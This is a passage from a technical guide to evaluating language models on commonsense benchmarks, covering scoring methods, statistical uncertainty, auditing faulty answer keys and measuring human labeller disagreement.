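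Chizhov and colleagues found that the total score fell as endings got longer, while the average scores per token and per byte rose. Dividing by length therefore reverses the bias but doesn't remove it.

No single correction works best everywhere. Gu and colleagues compared four corrections on 15 base models. On HellaSwag, dividing by the number of characters gave the highest score for all 15. On CommonsenseQA, where most answers are a word or two, PMI was best for eight models and dividing by characters for five.

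WinoGrande allows a neater way to control for length, which *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) uses. The evaluator puts each name into the blank and compares the log-likelihood of the words that follow it. In the question about Robert and Samuel, those words are "had less time to get ready for school" in both cases, so the two scores cover text of the same length.

### When the method matters more than the model

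Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, ran 22 open models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families through both methods, dividing log-likelihood by the number of tokens. The prompts contained no solved examples. These are the average accuracies:

| Benchmark | Chance | Letter scoring | Log-likelihood scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 34.4% | 70.8% |
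| PIQA | 50% | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 58.1% | 65.6% |

These models seem hardly able to tell a sensible ending from a silly one when scored only by letter, and seem to fail most CommonsenseQA questions when scored only by log-likelihood. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the form of the questions. A HellaSwag ending continues a passage, which models learn to do from ordinary text, while a CommonsenseQA option makes most sense alongside the other options. Solved examples in the prompt narrowed the gap, but even ten often didn't close it.

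The gap between multiple-choice and log-likelihood scores also depends on the model. Chizhov and colleagues ran HellaSwag on two larger instruction-tuned models with 32 billion parameters each. Qwen 2.5 scored 92% when it saw all four endings and replied with a number, and 84% by log-likelihood. OLMo 2 scored 86% and 87% respectively. A low multiple-choice score on HellaSwag may reflect unfamiliarity with the format rather than poor common sense.

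Differences like these can largely reverse a ranking. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) scored six small Norwegian models on the same tasks in two ways, changing the question format, normalisation, metric and method of averaging. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of −0.6. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings order alike minus the share they order differently, so it runs from −1 to 1. Six models make 15 pairs, so −0.6 means that the two rankings ordered three pairs alike and twelve differently.

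Reports often give a score without making the scoring method clear. Gu and colleagues collected the scores that different reports gave for the same models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Llama 3 8B scored 60.2% on a public leaderboard that used log-likelihood scoring and 78.6% in Meta's own report, which used letter scoring. It was about level with the older Llama 2 13B (59.4%) on the leaderboard but 11 points ahead of it in Meta's figures.

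Two teams can also get different scores for the same model without knowing why. Gevers and colleagues measured 66% on WinoGrande for Google's Gemma 2 27B, while Google had reported 83.7%. Gevers and colleagues got 74% for the smaller Gemma 2 9B, so something in their run probably lowered the larger model's score. They add that developers' reports don't make clear whether the scores come from the validation questions or the test questions.

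### Reading the answer out of a reply

When a model answers in free text, the evaluator needs a rule for finding the answer in the reply. A strict rule, which accepts only one format, marks some correct answers wrong. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) used both a strict rule and a looser one that accepted correct answers in the wrong format. Human raters checked answers that only the looser rule had accepted and agreed with it in 98.1% of cases. A strict rule therefore measures how well a model follows the format as well as what it knows, and an evaluator should at least report how many replies could not be read.

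Evaluators also choose how many points each answer earns. Accuracy doesn't penalize wrong answers, so a model loses nothing by guessing. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried six alternatives from educational testing on 31 models. Under negative marking, the model may decline to answer, and a wrong answer loses 1/(*n* − 1) points, where *n* is the number of options. With five options, a blind guess earns 1/5 × 1 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0 points on average.

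Negative marking ranked the models much as accuracy did. On easy questions, the models rarely declined to answer. Asking them to cross out every wrong option changed the ranking more, and the paper suggests using this to separate models that are nearly tied on accuracy.

### What step-by-step reasoning adds

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reported that large models solve many more problems if the prompt leads them to write out their reasoning first, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. In its tests, the technique raised the score of Google's PaLM 540B on school arithmetic problems from 17.9% to 56.9%. On CommonsenseQA, the same model improved only from 78.1% to 79.9%, and two OpenAI models got worse, with GPT-3 falling from 79.5% to 73.5% and Codex from 82.3% to 77.9%.

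Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, tested whether this pattern was general. They gathered 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers and found average gains of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average performance rose from 56.1 to 56.8. Their own tests of 14 models showed little or no gain on CommonsenseQA, PIQA, Social IQa and WinoGrande.

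Their explanation is that written steps help mostly by carrying out a calculation and keeping track of its intermediate results. The question about catching water in an upright cup requires no calculation, so the answer depends on whether the model uses the right fact.

Those results describe models that reasoned in writing only when prompted. Many newer models have learned to reason at length before they answer, and Ariel and colleagues report that users can no longer switch this off in the flagship models of three leading developers. That makes the benefit of reasoning hard to measure, because it requires comparing answers given with and without reasoning. Even when Ariel and colleagues told 29 open models not to show any working under any circumstances, the models gave long replies to a third of the questions.

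They therefore also forced direct answers by writing the start of the model's reply and cutting the reply off after 16 tokens. On competition mathematics, step-by-step reasoning raised the score of Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship, by 2.7 points over its score when asked for the answer alone, and by 16.0 points over its score with forced answers.

Hidden reasoning of this kind probably doesn't explain why the earlier studies found no gain on commonsense questions. Sprague and colleagues checked that direct answers came early in the reply. The prompts in the 2022 study included solved examples, and Ariel and colleagues found that five such examples cut the share of long replies on arithmetic from 43.7% to 4.0%. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, reasoning added a median of only 0.7 points.

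Evidence from 2026 on whether reasoning helps with everyday questions is mixed. Tang compared the standard and reasoning versions of two models on trick questions. Reasoning helped most with questions about what a speaker really means, raising scores by 26.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 33.3 for Claude Opus 4.6, but it lowered scores in several other categories. These gains are consistent with about 15 answers per category, in which case 26.7 points would be four more right answers. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared pairs of related models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. In every pair, the reasoning model did better on one benchmark and worse on a second. On a third, the reasoning models did worse in most comparisons.

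Neither study used the standard commonsense benchmarks, so the effect on those benchmarks remains uncertain for current models. An evaluator who wants to know how a model will behave in use should test it with the reasoning setting its users will have.

### Where scores stand now

Recent scores on CommonsenseQA are lower than the 89.4% of 2021. *ABCD* (2026) tested small open models with solved examples in the prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 66.1% to 77.9% across the variants of one prompt format and 66.7% to 67.7% across the variants of another. DeepSeek's small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3, scored 41.2% to 58.9% with the first format and 42.0% to 45.3% with the second.

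These figures don't mean that models have got worse. The 2021 system had trained on the benchmark's training questions and could look up facts in ConceptNet, while the recent models were given only a prompt. The recent models are also far smaller than the flagship models of 2026.

Current scores for flagship models are harder to find, because tests of them now tend to use more difficult questions. *Check The Scoreboard* included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro but tested them on school science, college subjects and graduate subjects. The models differed little in accuracy on the school science questions.

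Commonsense benchmarks still appear in reports on open models. Chizhov and colleagues note that the reports for Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 include HellaSwag. Anyone who wants a CommonsenseQA score for a 2026 flagship model will probably have to run the test themselves.

### How much of a score is luck

A benchmark is a sample of the questions someone might ask, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. If a model's true accuracy is *p* and the test has *n* questions, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). CommonsenseQA has 1,221 validation questions, which evaluators use because the test answers aren't public. At 85% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/1,221), or 1.02 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about twice that far on either side, from about 83% to 87%.

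The confidence interval narrows as accuracy rises, but not enough for measuring rare failures. At 97% accuracy it is about plus or minus 1 point, which puts the failure rate between 2% and 4%, a twofold range.

Suppose model A answers 1,038 of the 1,221 questions correctly (85%) and model B answers 1,062 (87%). If the two models had taken separate tests of this size, the difference would be 2 points with a margin of 2.8 either way, which is not enough to call B better. But they answered the same questions, and a question that both got right or both got wrong can't separate them. Only the questions on which exactly one was right matter:

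- If B alone was right on 32 questions and A alone on 8, the difference of 2 points has a margin of about 1 point, so B is almost certainly better on questions like these.
- If B alone was right on 132 questions and A alone on 108, the margin is about 2.5 points, and the difference could easily be luck.

The two models have the same total scores in both cases. Only a paired test, which compares the models question by question, can distinguish the cases. The 95% margin of error for the difference in accuracy is 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of questions, *b* is the number that only the first model got right, and *c* is the number that only the second got right.

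Sprague and colleagues used the paired bootstrap to compare the same model with and without reasoning. This method draws a new set of questions at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, keeps both answers to each question together, and recalculates the difference between the two scores. Repeating this many times shows how much the difference varies by chance. They made 182 comparisons (14 models on 13 datasets), and at the usual 5% threshold about nine would look significant by chance even if reasoning had no effect. They therefore divided the threshold by 182 (a Bonferroni correction). Reasoning gave a significant gain in 59 comparisons, and 26 of those were on two broad knowledge tests that include mathematics.

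Sampling error covers only the variation that comes from which questions are in the test. It leaves out errors in the answer key and the effects of the prompt and scoring method. For this reason, Gu and colleagues use only 1,000 questions from the larger benchmarks. At 85% accuracy, that widens the interval to ±2.2 points, which is small compared with the 18-point gap between two published scores for Llama 3 8B.

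### What a report must state

Another team can repeat a run only if the report gives:

- the exact version of the model, whether it is a base model or one trained to follow instructions, and its reasoning setting
- the set of questions (validation or test), how many there were and how the evaluator chose any sample
- the full prompt, including any solved examples, down to the spaces
- the scoring method and, for log-likelihood scoring, the normalisation
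- for free generation, the sampling temperature (how much randomness the model uses in choosing words), the limit on length, the rule for extracting answers and the number of replies it could not read
- the number of runs and the 95% interval
- the model's answer to every question

Spaces matter because most models treat the letter "A" at the start of a line and "A" after a space as different tokens. Gu and colleagues put a space before each letter in the list of options so that the model reads the same tokens that the evaluator scores.

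A record of the model's answer to each question takes little space and lets later researchers run a paired test against a new model without rerunning the old one.

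## Checking the answer key

A program may mark an answer wrong because the model made a mistake, the question is faulty, the answer key is wrong, or the program parsed the reply incorrectly. All four lower the score by the same amount, so an evaluator who wants to know how often a model fails on clear questions has to read the questions and replies marked wrong.

### Four kinds of faulty question

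Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, examined 250 questions from CommonsenseQA and Social IQa. Their examples cover most of the ways in which a question can go wrong:

- The gold answer is wrong. Plain cases are easiest to find in arithmetic. One school problem says that someone has 14 bags of cookies, asks how many bags there are, and has 2 as its gold answer. Commonsense questions are rarely that clear-cut. In a Social IQa question, Ash retakes a failed test and makes up for it. People rated "proud" as Ash's most likely feeling, but the gold answer is one of the other options, "relieved" or "accomplished".
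- There are several good answers. A CommonsenseQA question asks what people might do plenty of when they watch a film with friends. "Enjoy stories", "pass time" and "have fun" are all reasonable.
- There is no good answer. Another CommonsenseQA question asks what a person needs to do if their captain dies at sea. The options are to cross a street, have a party, experience life, cross a road or "man crew".
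- The question is incoherent. In a Social IQa story, Jesse breaks her leg and can't take the students on a trip. The question asks what Tracy needs to do beforehand, but nobody called Tracy appears in the story.

An evaluator can correct a wrong gold answer and keep the question. A question with several good answers can also stay if the scoring program accepts all of them. The evaluator has to remove questions that make no sense or have no good answer.

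Some wrong options don't fit the question. For example, "old movie" is an option in a question about the region of a town where one would find a dime store. The gold answer is still correct, but a distractor like that makes it easier to find, as do the ungrammatical wrong endings that Chizhov and colleagues found in HellaSwag.

### Rating each option separately

Palta and colleagues tested how often the gold answer is the best option. They took 125 validation questions from each of the two benchmarks and asked people to rate each option separately, on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Each of the 1,000 options got five ratings. No one rated two options from the same question, so raters could not compare them.

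If an answer's plausibility depends on the question and not on the other options listed, the gold answer should have the highest average rating. For 28 of the 125 questions taken from each benchmark (22.4%), another option had a higher average rating.

They then read all of these doubtful questions and an equal number of randomly chosen questions on which the ratings and the gold answer agreed. Most of the doubtful questions had a visible problem, usually ambiguity or an option that didn't fit, while most of the others had none.

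Models and people both did worse on the doubtful questions. The table gives the share of answers that matched the gold answer. The row for people uses new votes, in which five to ten people saw all the options and chose one.

| | CommonsenseQA, doubtful | CommonsenseQA, rest | Social IQa, doubtful | Social IQa, rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.3% | 92.0% | 53.8% | 89.9% |
| Average of nine models | 63.4% | 82.8% | 53.8% | 84.1% |
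| People | 70.4% | 92.6% | 71.2% | 94.4% |

Each model saw ten solved examples in its prompt. These evidently came from the same 125 questions, because the Social IQa examples include one that Palta and colleagues had classed as doubtful. That leaves 115 test questions behind these percentages. GPT-4's scores on CommonsenseQA fit 16 correct answers out of 27 doubtful questions and 81 out of the other 88. The total is 97 out of 115, or 84.3%, which matches the overall score in the paper.

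GPT-4 made 18 errors on CommonsenseQA, and 11 of them were on doubtful questions, which make up less than a quarter of the test. On Social IQa, 12 of its 21 errors were on doubtful questions. Counting all 18 CommonsenseQA errors gives GPT-4 a failure rate of 15.7%. The rate is 8.0% on the questions where the ratings support the gold answer, and the seven errors there also need checking.

### A mismatch is weak evidence of a wrong gold answer

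When Palta and colleagues showed people the whole question with all its options, the majority choice matched the gold answer in more than 87% of cases on both benchmarks, so the 22.4% figure is not the share of wrong gold answers.

Even people's own choices matched the highest-rated option in only 77.2% of CommonsenseQA questions and 77.9% of Social IQa questions. The ratings differed from people's choices about as often as they differed from the gold answers, so much of the mismatch probably comes from rating options in isolation.

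Chance also accounts for some of the mismatches between the gold answer and the highest-rated option. In CommonsenseQA, the gold answer had an average rating of 4.23 and the highest-rated option 4.33. That gap of 0.10 comes entirely from the 22.4% of questions with a mismatch, so in those questions the gold answer fell short by about 0.45 points on average (0.10/0.224). With five raters, one person giving a 4 instead of a 2 changes an option's average by 0.4.

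GPT-4 matched the gold answer on 59.3% of the doubtful questions. A strong model would rarely do so if most of those answers were wrong, so this result also suggests that most of them are right.

The number of GPT-4's errors on doubtful questions also depends on how one picks those questions. In an appendix, Palta and colleagues pick them by the new votes instead of the ratings. The percentages reported there are consistent with only six doubtful CommonsenseQA questions, which account for three of GPT-4's 18 errors. This method should have flagged every question on which the vote went against the gold answer. But people's votes matched the gold answer on only 91.7% of the questions it did not flag, so it seems to have flagged mainly questions with close votes.

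Voting also has a weakness, because people have to choose an answer even when the question is flawed. Most people asked about the dead captain would presumably settle for "man crew", and the question would pass. Palta and colleagues therefore recommend adding an option such as "question does not make sense".

Wrong gold answers therefore probably affect fewer than 13% of the questions in these two benchmarks, though faults of all kinds could affect more. Some of the doubtful questions aren't faulty, since people sometimes disagree about everyday matters. All the raters lived in the United States and had degrees, so other people might find different questions doubtful.

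### How a faulty key hides differences between models

Suppose that a share *e* of the questions have a wrong gold answer, and that every question has *k* options, one of which is truly right. A model picks the truly right option with probability *a*. The score it gets is made up of two parts:

- On the questions with a correct gold answer, a share 1 − *e*, the model matches the key whenever it is right. This contributes *a*(1 − *e*).
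- On the questions with a wrong gold answer, the model can match the key only by being wrong in the same way. It is wrong with probability 1 − *a*. If it then picks evenly among the *k* − 1 wrong options, it hits the one in the key with probability 1/(*k* − 1). This contributes *e*(1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1).

The observed accuracy is the sum:

observed accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + *e*(1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1)

Suppose each question has five options, 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, and the errors of the key and the model are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. A model that gets 1% of questions wrong then scores 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01/4 = 89.1%, for a measured error rate of 10.9%. A model that gets 5% wrong scores 85.6%, for a measured error rate of 14.4%. The second model makes five times as many errors as the first, but its measured error rate is only about a third higher.

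The difference between the two models barely changes, from 4.0 to 3.5 percentage points. A faulty key has little effect on a comparison between two good models, because both miss the same faulty questions and a paired test ignores questions that both missed. It has a much larger effect on estimates of how often a model fails. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025), a paper on writing benchmarks with language models, uses a similar formula but gives every model the same chance of matching a wrong gold answer.

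As models get better, wrong answers in the key account for a larger share of their apparent errors. In the example, they account for 69% of the weaker model's apparent errors and 92% of the stronger model's.

An evaluator can solve the formula for *a* and correct the score without reading any questions, but only if they know *e* very precisely. With an observed accuracy of 89.1%, a key error rate of 10% implies a true failure rate of 1%, but a key error rate of 8% implies 3.2%. An estimate of 10% from a sample of 125 questions has a margin of error of about five points either way, so the evaluator has to find the faulty questions themselves.

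### When the model and the key make the same mistakes

The formula assumes that a model's errors are independent of the errors in the key. But a tempting distractor can mislead both the model and the person who wrote the gold answer. A model that has seen the benchmark in training may also have learned the key's wrong answers.

Let *m* be the probability that a model matches the key on a question with a wrong gold answer. The model's observed accuracy is *a*(1 − *e*) + *em*. In the example above, *m* is about 1% for the model with a 5% failure rate. If *m* rose above 36%, that model would score higher than the one with a 1% failure rate, and the ranking would be backwards.

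In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) tested 114 models on seven benchmarks, some of which ask which of two or more replies is better. Skywork-Reward V2, a model that scores other models' replies, agreed with 78% of the gold answers that seemed to be wrong, while similar models agreed with 38%. Land and Bikel think the model's training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them, but the answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

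Different faults in an answer key lower a perfect model's score by different amounts, so an evaluator should count each kind separately. If the key marks a wrong answer as correct, the model loses the whole point. If a question has two equally good answers and the key lists only one, a model that picks between them at random loses half a point on average. If a question has five options and none is good, the model has to guess and loses 0.8 points on average.

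### Reading every question that a model misses

To make their "platinum" sets, Vendrow and colleagues give each question to several strong models and read only the questions where at least one model's answer differs from the key. They correct wrong answers in the key and remove questions that are ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete.

On a random sample of 200 Winograd questions, they removed five and corrected none. The average number of errors per model fell only from 16.6 to 15.0, so this key was nearly clean and most of the errors were real. The results on the remaining 195 questions include:

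| Model | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 3 | 1.5% | 0.5% to 4.4% |
| o1, with high reasoning effort | 5 | 2.6% | 1.1% to 5.9% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 | 5.1% | 2.8% to 9.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22 | 11.3% | 7.6% to 16.5% |
| Mistral Small | 39 | 20.0% | 15.0% to 26.2% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which suits low error rates. The top two models are too close to separate, but the models at the top and bottom of the table clearly differ. The ranking also differs from the one on mathematics, where o1 did best.

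Most of the models got the question about the pen and the coffee wrong, though its gold answer was right. A program that deleted every question on which most models disagree with the key would have deleted this one, and a program that took the majority answer as correct would have replaced the right answer with a wrong one. A person who reads the question sees at once that the coffee got full of ink. The questions that most models miss include both the worst errors in a key and the most informative failures of the models, and someone has to read them to tell the two apart.

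Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses an error in the answer key when every model gives the same wrong answer, because nobody then reads the question. According to their dataset card on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, they checked 118 of the 195 Winograd questions by hand and kept the other 77 only because all the models agreed with the key.

Of the 123 questions checked, five (4%) were bad. At that rate, the 77 unchecked questions would contain about three bad ones, though the true number is probably lower because models tend to disagree about bad questions. Still, a newer model might answer one of them sensibly and lose a point. Anyone who runs a new model on a cleaned benchmark should read each of the model's errors on unchecked questions.

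The blind spot has let errors through in practice. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, re-examined GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Vendrow and colleagues had already cleaned. An expert found 16 more invalid questions.

### Finding suspicious questions in many models' answers

Truong and colleagues found those questions by looking for patterns in the answers of 90 models. Models that do well on the rest of the test should be more likely to answer a sound question correctly. If stronger models tend to get a question wrong and weaker ones tend to get it right, the question may be flawed. To measure this, they calculated the tetrachoric correlation, a statistic for pairs of right-or-wrong results, between each question and every other question. They then averaged each question's correlations and read the questions with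 the lowest averages first.

Truong and colleagues applied their method to nine benchmarks, including OpenbookQA, a set of 500 questions that draw heavily on common sense, and had people inspect the 50 most suspicious questions in each. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the inspected questions had real faults. The method needs many different models, because models with similar training make similar mistakes. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

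Some faults were in the program that marked the answers. For one GSM8K problem about the cost of popsicles and ice creams, the program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were invalid, and more than nine in ten of those had a marking problem. DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score before GSM8K was cleaned and the second-highest afterwards.

Land and Bikel use a more detailed model from educational testing called item response theory. It gives the probability that a model with ability *θ* matches the gold answer to a question:

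P(match) = *c* + (*d* − *c*) × *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

Here *σ* is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* (unrelated to the *a* for accuracy) is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The floor *c* is the chance that a very weak model matches the gold answer, and the ceiling *d* is the chance that an extremely strong one does. The ceiling is close to 1 for a hard but sound question and close to 0 for a question with a wrong gold answer, because stronger models are less likely to give that answer.

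Estimates of *d* tend to go to one extreme or the other, so Land and Bikel fit each question twice, once with *d* set to 1 and once with *d* set to 0. They treat a question as more suspicious the more the second fit improves on the first. GPT-5.4 judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions, out of about 19,000, had wrong gold answers. It based this judgment on the answers of several strong models, so the 95% reflects agreement with strong models more than agreement with people.

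A simpler method did almost as well. Ranking the questions by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the gold answer gave 91.5% among the top 200. An evaluator with answers from ten strong models can do this in a spreadsheet, without fitting any curves.

Land and Bikel's benchmarks cover subjects such as mathematics and science, where ten strong models that agree with one another are usually right. None of the benchmarks tests everyday common sense, where a method like theirs would probably be less precise because strong models can share the same mistake on a trick question like the one about the pen.

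### What audits with 2026 models have found

Audits using 2026 models cover coding, physics and word meanings rather than everyday questions, but they show that faults in an answer key matter more as models improve. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-marked answers on several physics benchmarks. Faults in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of the apparent errors they checked, and mistakes in marking accounted for some of the rest. The leading models were much better at physics than their published scores suggested.

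*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) is a cleaned version of a benchmark in which models fix real software. The strongest systems now pass more than 99% of its tasks, while cheaper and open models pass between 87.2% and 97.5%, so the benchmark can still distinguish between them. Reading the failures of strong models revealed 39 faulty tasks that an inspection of the test materials had missed. Some faults became apparent only when a test rejected a capable model's reasonable solution.

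Cleaning the labels has limits where people don't agree on the answer. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) covers the task of choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. Correcting the labels raised the measured accuracy of the leading models, but on very fine distinctions between senses, the models and the human experts still disagreed with the labels and with one another.

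These results suggest that on an uncleaned commonsense benchmark, most of a 2026 flagship model's apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. That makes it more important to read the errors, since the model's real failures would be a small minority of them. Reading them also takes less time, because a model that scores 95% on the 1,221 CommonsenseQA validation questions has only about 60 apparent errors.

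### What a perfect score proves

Even if the answer key has no errors, a model that answers all 195 Winograd questions correctly may have been lucky in which questions it was asked. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of no failures on *n* questions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest plausible *p* is the value that makes this probability 5%.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. With 195 questions, this gives 3/195, the 1.5% limit mentioned earlier.

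A model with a true failure rate of 1% has a 14% chance (0.99^195) of answering all 195 questions correctly. This is why Vendrow and colleagues warn that their smaller sets may not distinguish a failure rate of zero from one of 1%.

The rule of three requires independent questions, but Winograd questions often come in twin pairs. If a model always failed both twins or neither, 195 questions would count as only about 100 independent ones, and the upper limit on the error rate would be about 3%. Asking the same 195 questions ten times doesn't produce 1,950 independent questions either, since a model may give the same wrong answer every time.

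Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, show that a model's failures on a problem can cluster around one value. They took school mathematics problems and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. The small model gpt-oss-20b almost always solved a problem about juggling balls, but 82% of its failures came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A test that left out that fraction would have missed most of the failures.

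Kim and colleagues calculate that it takes about ten million runs to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within a tenth of its value. To reduce that number, they run a first batch, note which names and numbers occur in the failures, and draw those more often in the next batch. They then count each failure for less, in proportion to how much more often its version came up, so the estimate is still correct for the full set of versions. In the best case, this took 156 times fewer runs.

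Kim and colleagues found real differences among models that all score above 99.9%. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and a small Qwen model failed 0.061% of the time, or 2.4 times as often. Measuring such small differences in common sense would be harder. A program can work out the new answer when a number in a problem changes, but someone has to check that a Winograd sentence still works when its trophy and suitcase become a key and a pocket.

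### How to audit an answer key

An audit of CommonsenseQA's 1,221 validation questions could go like this. The counts are invented for illustration.

1. Run four or five strong models from different developers, including every model that the final comparison will cover. List each question that at least one of them missed. Suppose there are 300.
2. Read the replies that the program marked wrong and correct any marking errors. This comes before judging the questions because it is quick and can remove many apparent failures.
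3. Have two people answer each of the 300 questions without seeing the gold answer or the models' answers. They should be able to say that a question has several good answers, has none, or makes no sense.
4. Compare their answers with the key and sort the faulty questions into the four kinds. Correct a gold answer only where both people independently chose the same different option. Remove the other faulty questions, unless the program can accept several answers. Suppose this leaves 90 faulty questions.
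5. Draw 150 questions at random from the 921 that no model missed, and have the same two people answer those too. If they find three faulty ones, or 2%, the 921 probably contain about 18, though the true number could be anywhere from 4 to about 50. The key's overall fault rate is then about 108 out of 1,221, or 9%.
6. Score every model again on the cleaned set, and publish the old and new scores together with a list of the changes and the reason for each.

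The two people would answer 450 questions each, which would take 15 hours in all at a minute per question. Palta and colleagues paid $1,052, including the cost of the votes, to have crowd workers rate every option for 250 questions. At that price, the whole validation set would cost about $5,100.

Evaluators who look for faulty questions by reading models' errors should read the errors of every model in the comparison, because reading only one model's errors favours that model. If an evaluator removes the faulty questions that model A missed but keeps the ones that only model B missed, A's score rises even though A is no better.

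The rule of three also tells an evaluator how many questions to read in the fifth step. If a random sample contains no faulty questions, the fault rate among the rest is probably below three divided by the size of the sample:

| Questions read, none faulty | Fault rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |

How many questions to check depends on the claim. A 1% fault rate in the answer key is tolerable for a claim that a model fails on 5% of clear questions, but not for a claim that it fails on 0.5%, which calls for reading every question.

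An evaluator with several hundred errors to check and little time can start with the 50 questions on which the most models disagree with the key. That should uncover many of the key's wrong answers, but it isn't enough to estimate a failure rate.

The scores before and after the audit come from different sets of questions, so a model's accuracy can rise from 85% to 91% without any change in the model, and the 91% shouldn't be compared with another model's score on the original set. For example, a model that missed 180 of the 1,221 questions has an apparent failure rate of 14.7%. If 75 of those misses were among the 90 faulty questions, removing all 90 leaves 105 failures in 1,131 questions, or 9.3%.

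## When people disagree about the answer

Some of the questions an audit turns up contain no mistake. People read them carefully and still answer differently, because they know different things or live in different ways. One commonsense benchmark includes the sentence "a dog plays volleyball", which some people judge plausible and others implausible. Changing the gold answer can't fix this, because many readers would disagree with either answer. A model whose answer differs from the gold one hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

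### Telling disagreement from a mistake

An evaluator can tell a wrong gold answer from a contested question by having many people answer the question independently, without seeing the gold answer. If nearly all of them choose the same option and it isn't the gold answer, the gold answer is wrong. If they split between two options, the question is contested. Votes scattered over all the options suggest that the question is unclear.

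Five voters, a common number in benchmark work, are too few to show how a population divides on a question. If 60% of the population prefers one of two options, a majority of five random people will pick the other option 32% of the time, so the gold answer depends heavily on who happened to vote. A 4–1 vote is also hard to interpret, because it occurs about a third of the time whether 90% or 60% of the population prefers one option.

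Polling 20 people distinguishes fairly well between a question where 90% of people prefer one answer and a question where 60% do. If the evaluator calls a question clear when at least 16 of the 20 agree, the first fails the test about 4% of the time, and the second passes it about 5% of the time.

### Measuring agreement across a set of questions

To describe a whole set of labels, researchers use an agreement statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha. It compares how often people disagree with how often they would disagree if their answers had nothing to do with the questions:

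α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when everyone agrees on every question and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. In this example, three people answer four yes/no questions:

| Question | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no | no |
| 4 | no | no | no |

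Each question has three pairs of answers. On question 2, two of the three pairs disagree, and on the others none do, so *D*ₒ = (2/3)/4 = 0.167. *D*ₑ is the probability that two answers drawn at random from all twelve (five yes and seven no) differ, which is 2 × 5 × 7/(12 × 11) = 0.530. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.167/0.530 = 0.69.

Now suppose that everyone had answered "yes" to questions 3 and 4. One answer out of twelve still differs from the others on its question, but the total is now eleven yeses and one no, so *D*ₑ falls to 0.167 and alpha falls to 0. A low alpha can therefore mean that nearly all the answers were the same, and an evaluator should publish the raw votes beside it. The raw votes also show which questions are contested.

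### A noise audit of two benchmarks

In *A Noise Audit of Human-Labeled Benchmarks for Machine Commonsense Reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) measured disagreement on two benchmarks. TG-CSR asks about four situations, such as a camping trip and a dental cleaning, in both multiple-choice and true/false form. Six people, all PhD students or researchers, labelled its 2,379 items, and Santos, Mulvehill and colleagues (2023) published each person's labels in *TG-CSR*. ComVE, the source of the volleyball sentence, has pairs such as "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple". A group of 244 crowd workers labelled 2,000 of its sentences, giving five labels per sentence.

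The audit borrows its terms from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein about inconsistent judgments in courts and companies. It codes each label as 0 or 1 and splits the unwanted variation, called system noise, into parts:

- Level noise arises when some people say "plausible" more often than others. It is the standard deviation of the labellers' average labels.
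- Pattern noise arises when some questions divide people more than others. Kejriwal and colleagues take the standard deviation of the labels on each question, which is 0 if everyone agrees, and then the standard deviation of those figures across questions.
- The residual is the variation that neither of these explains.

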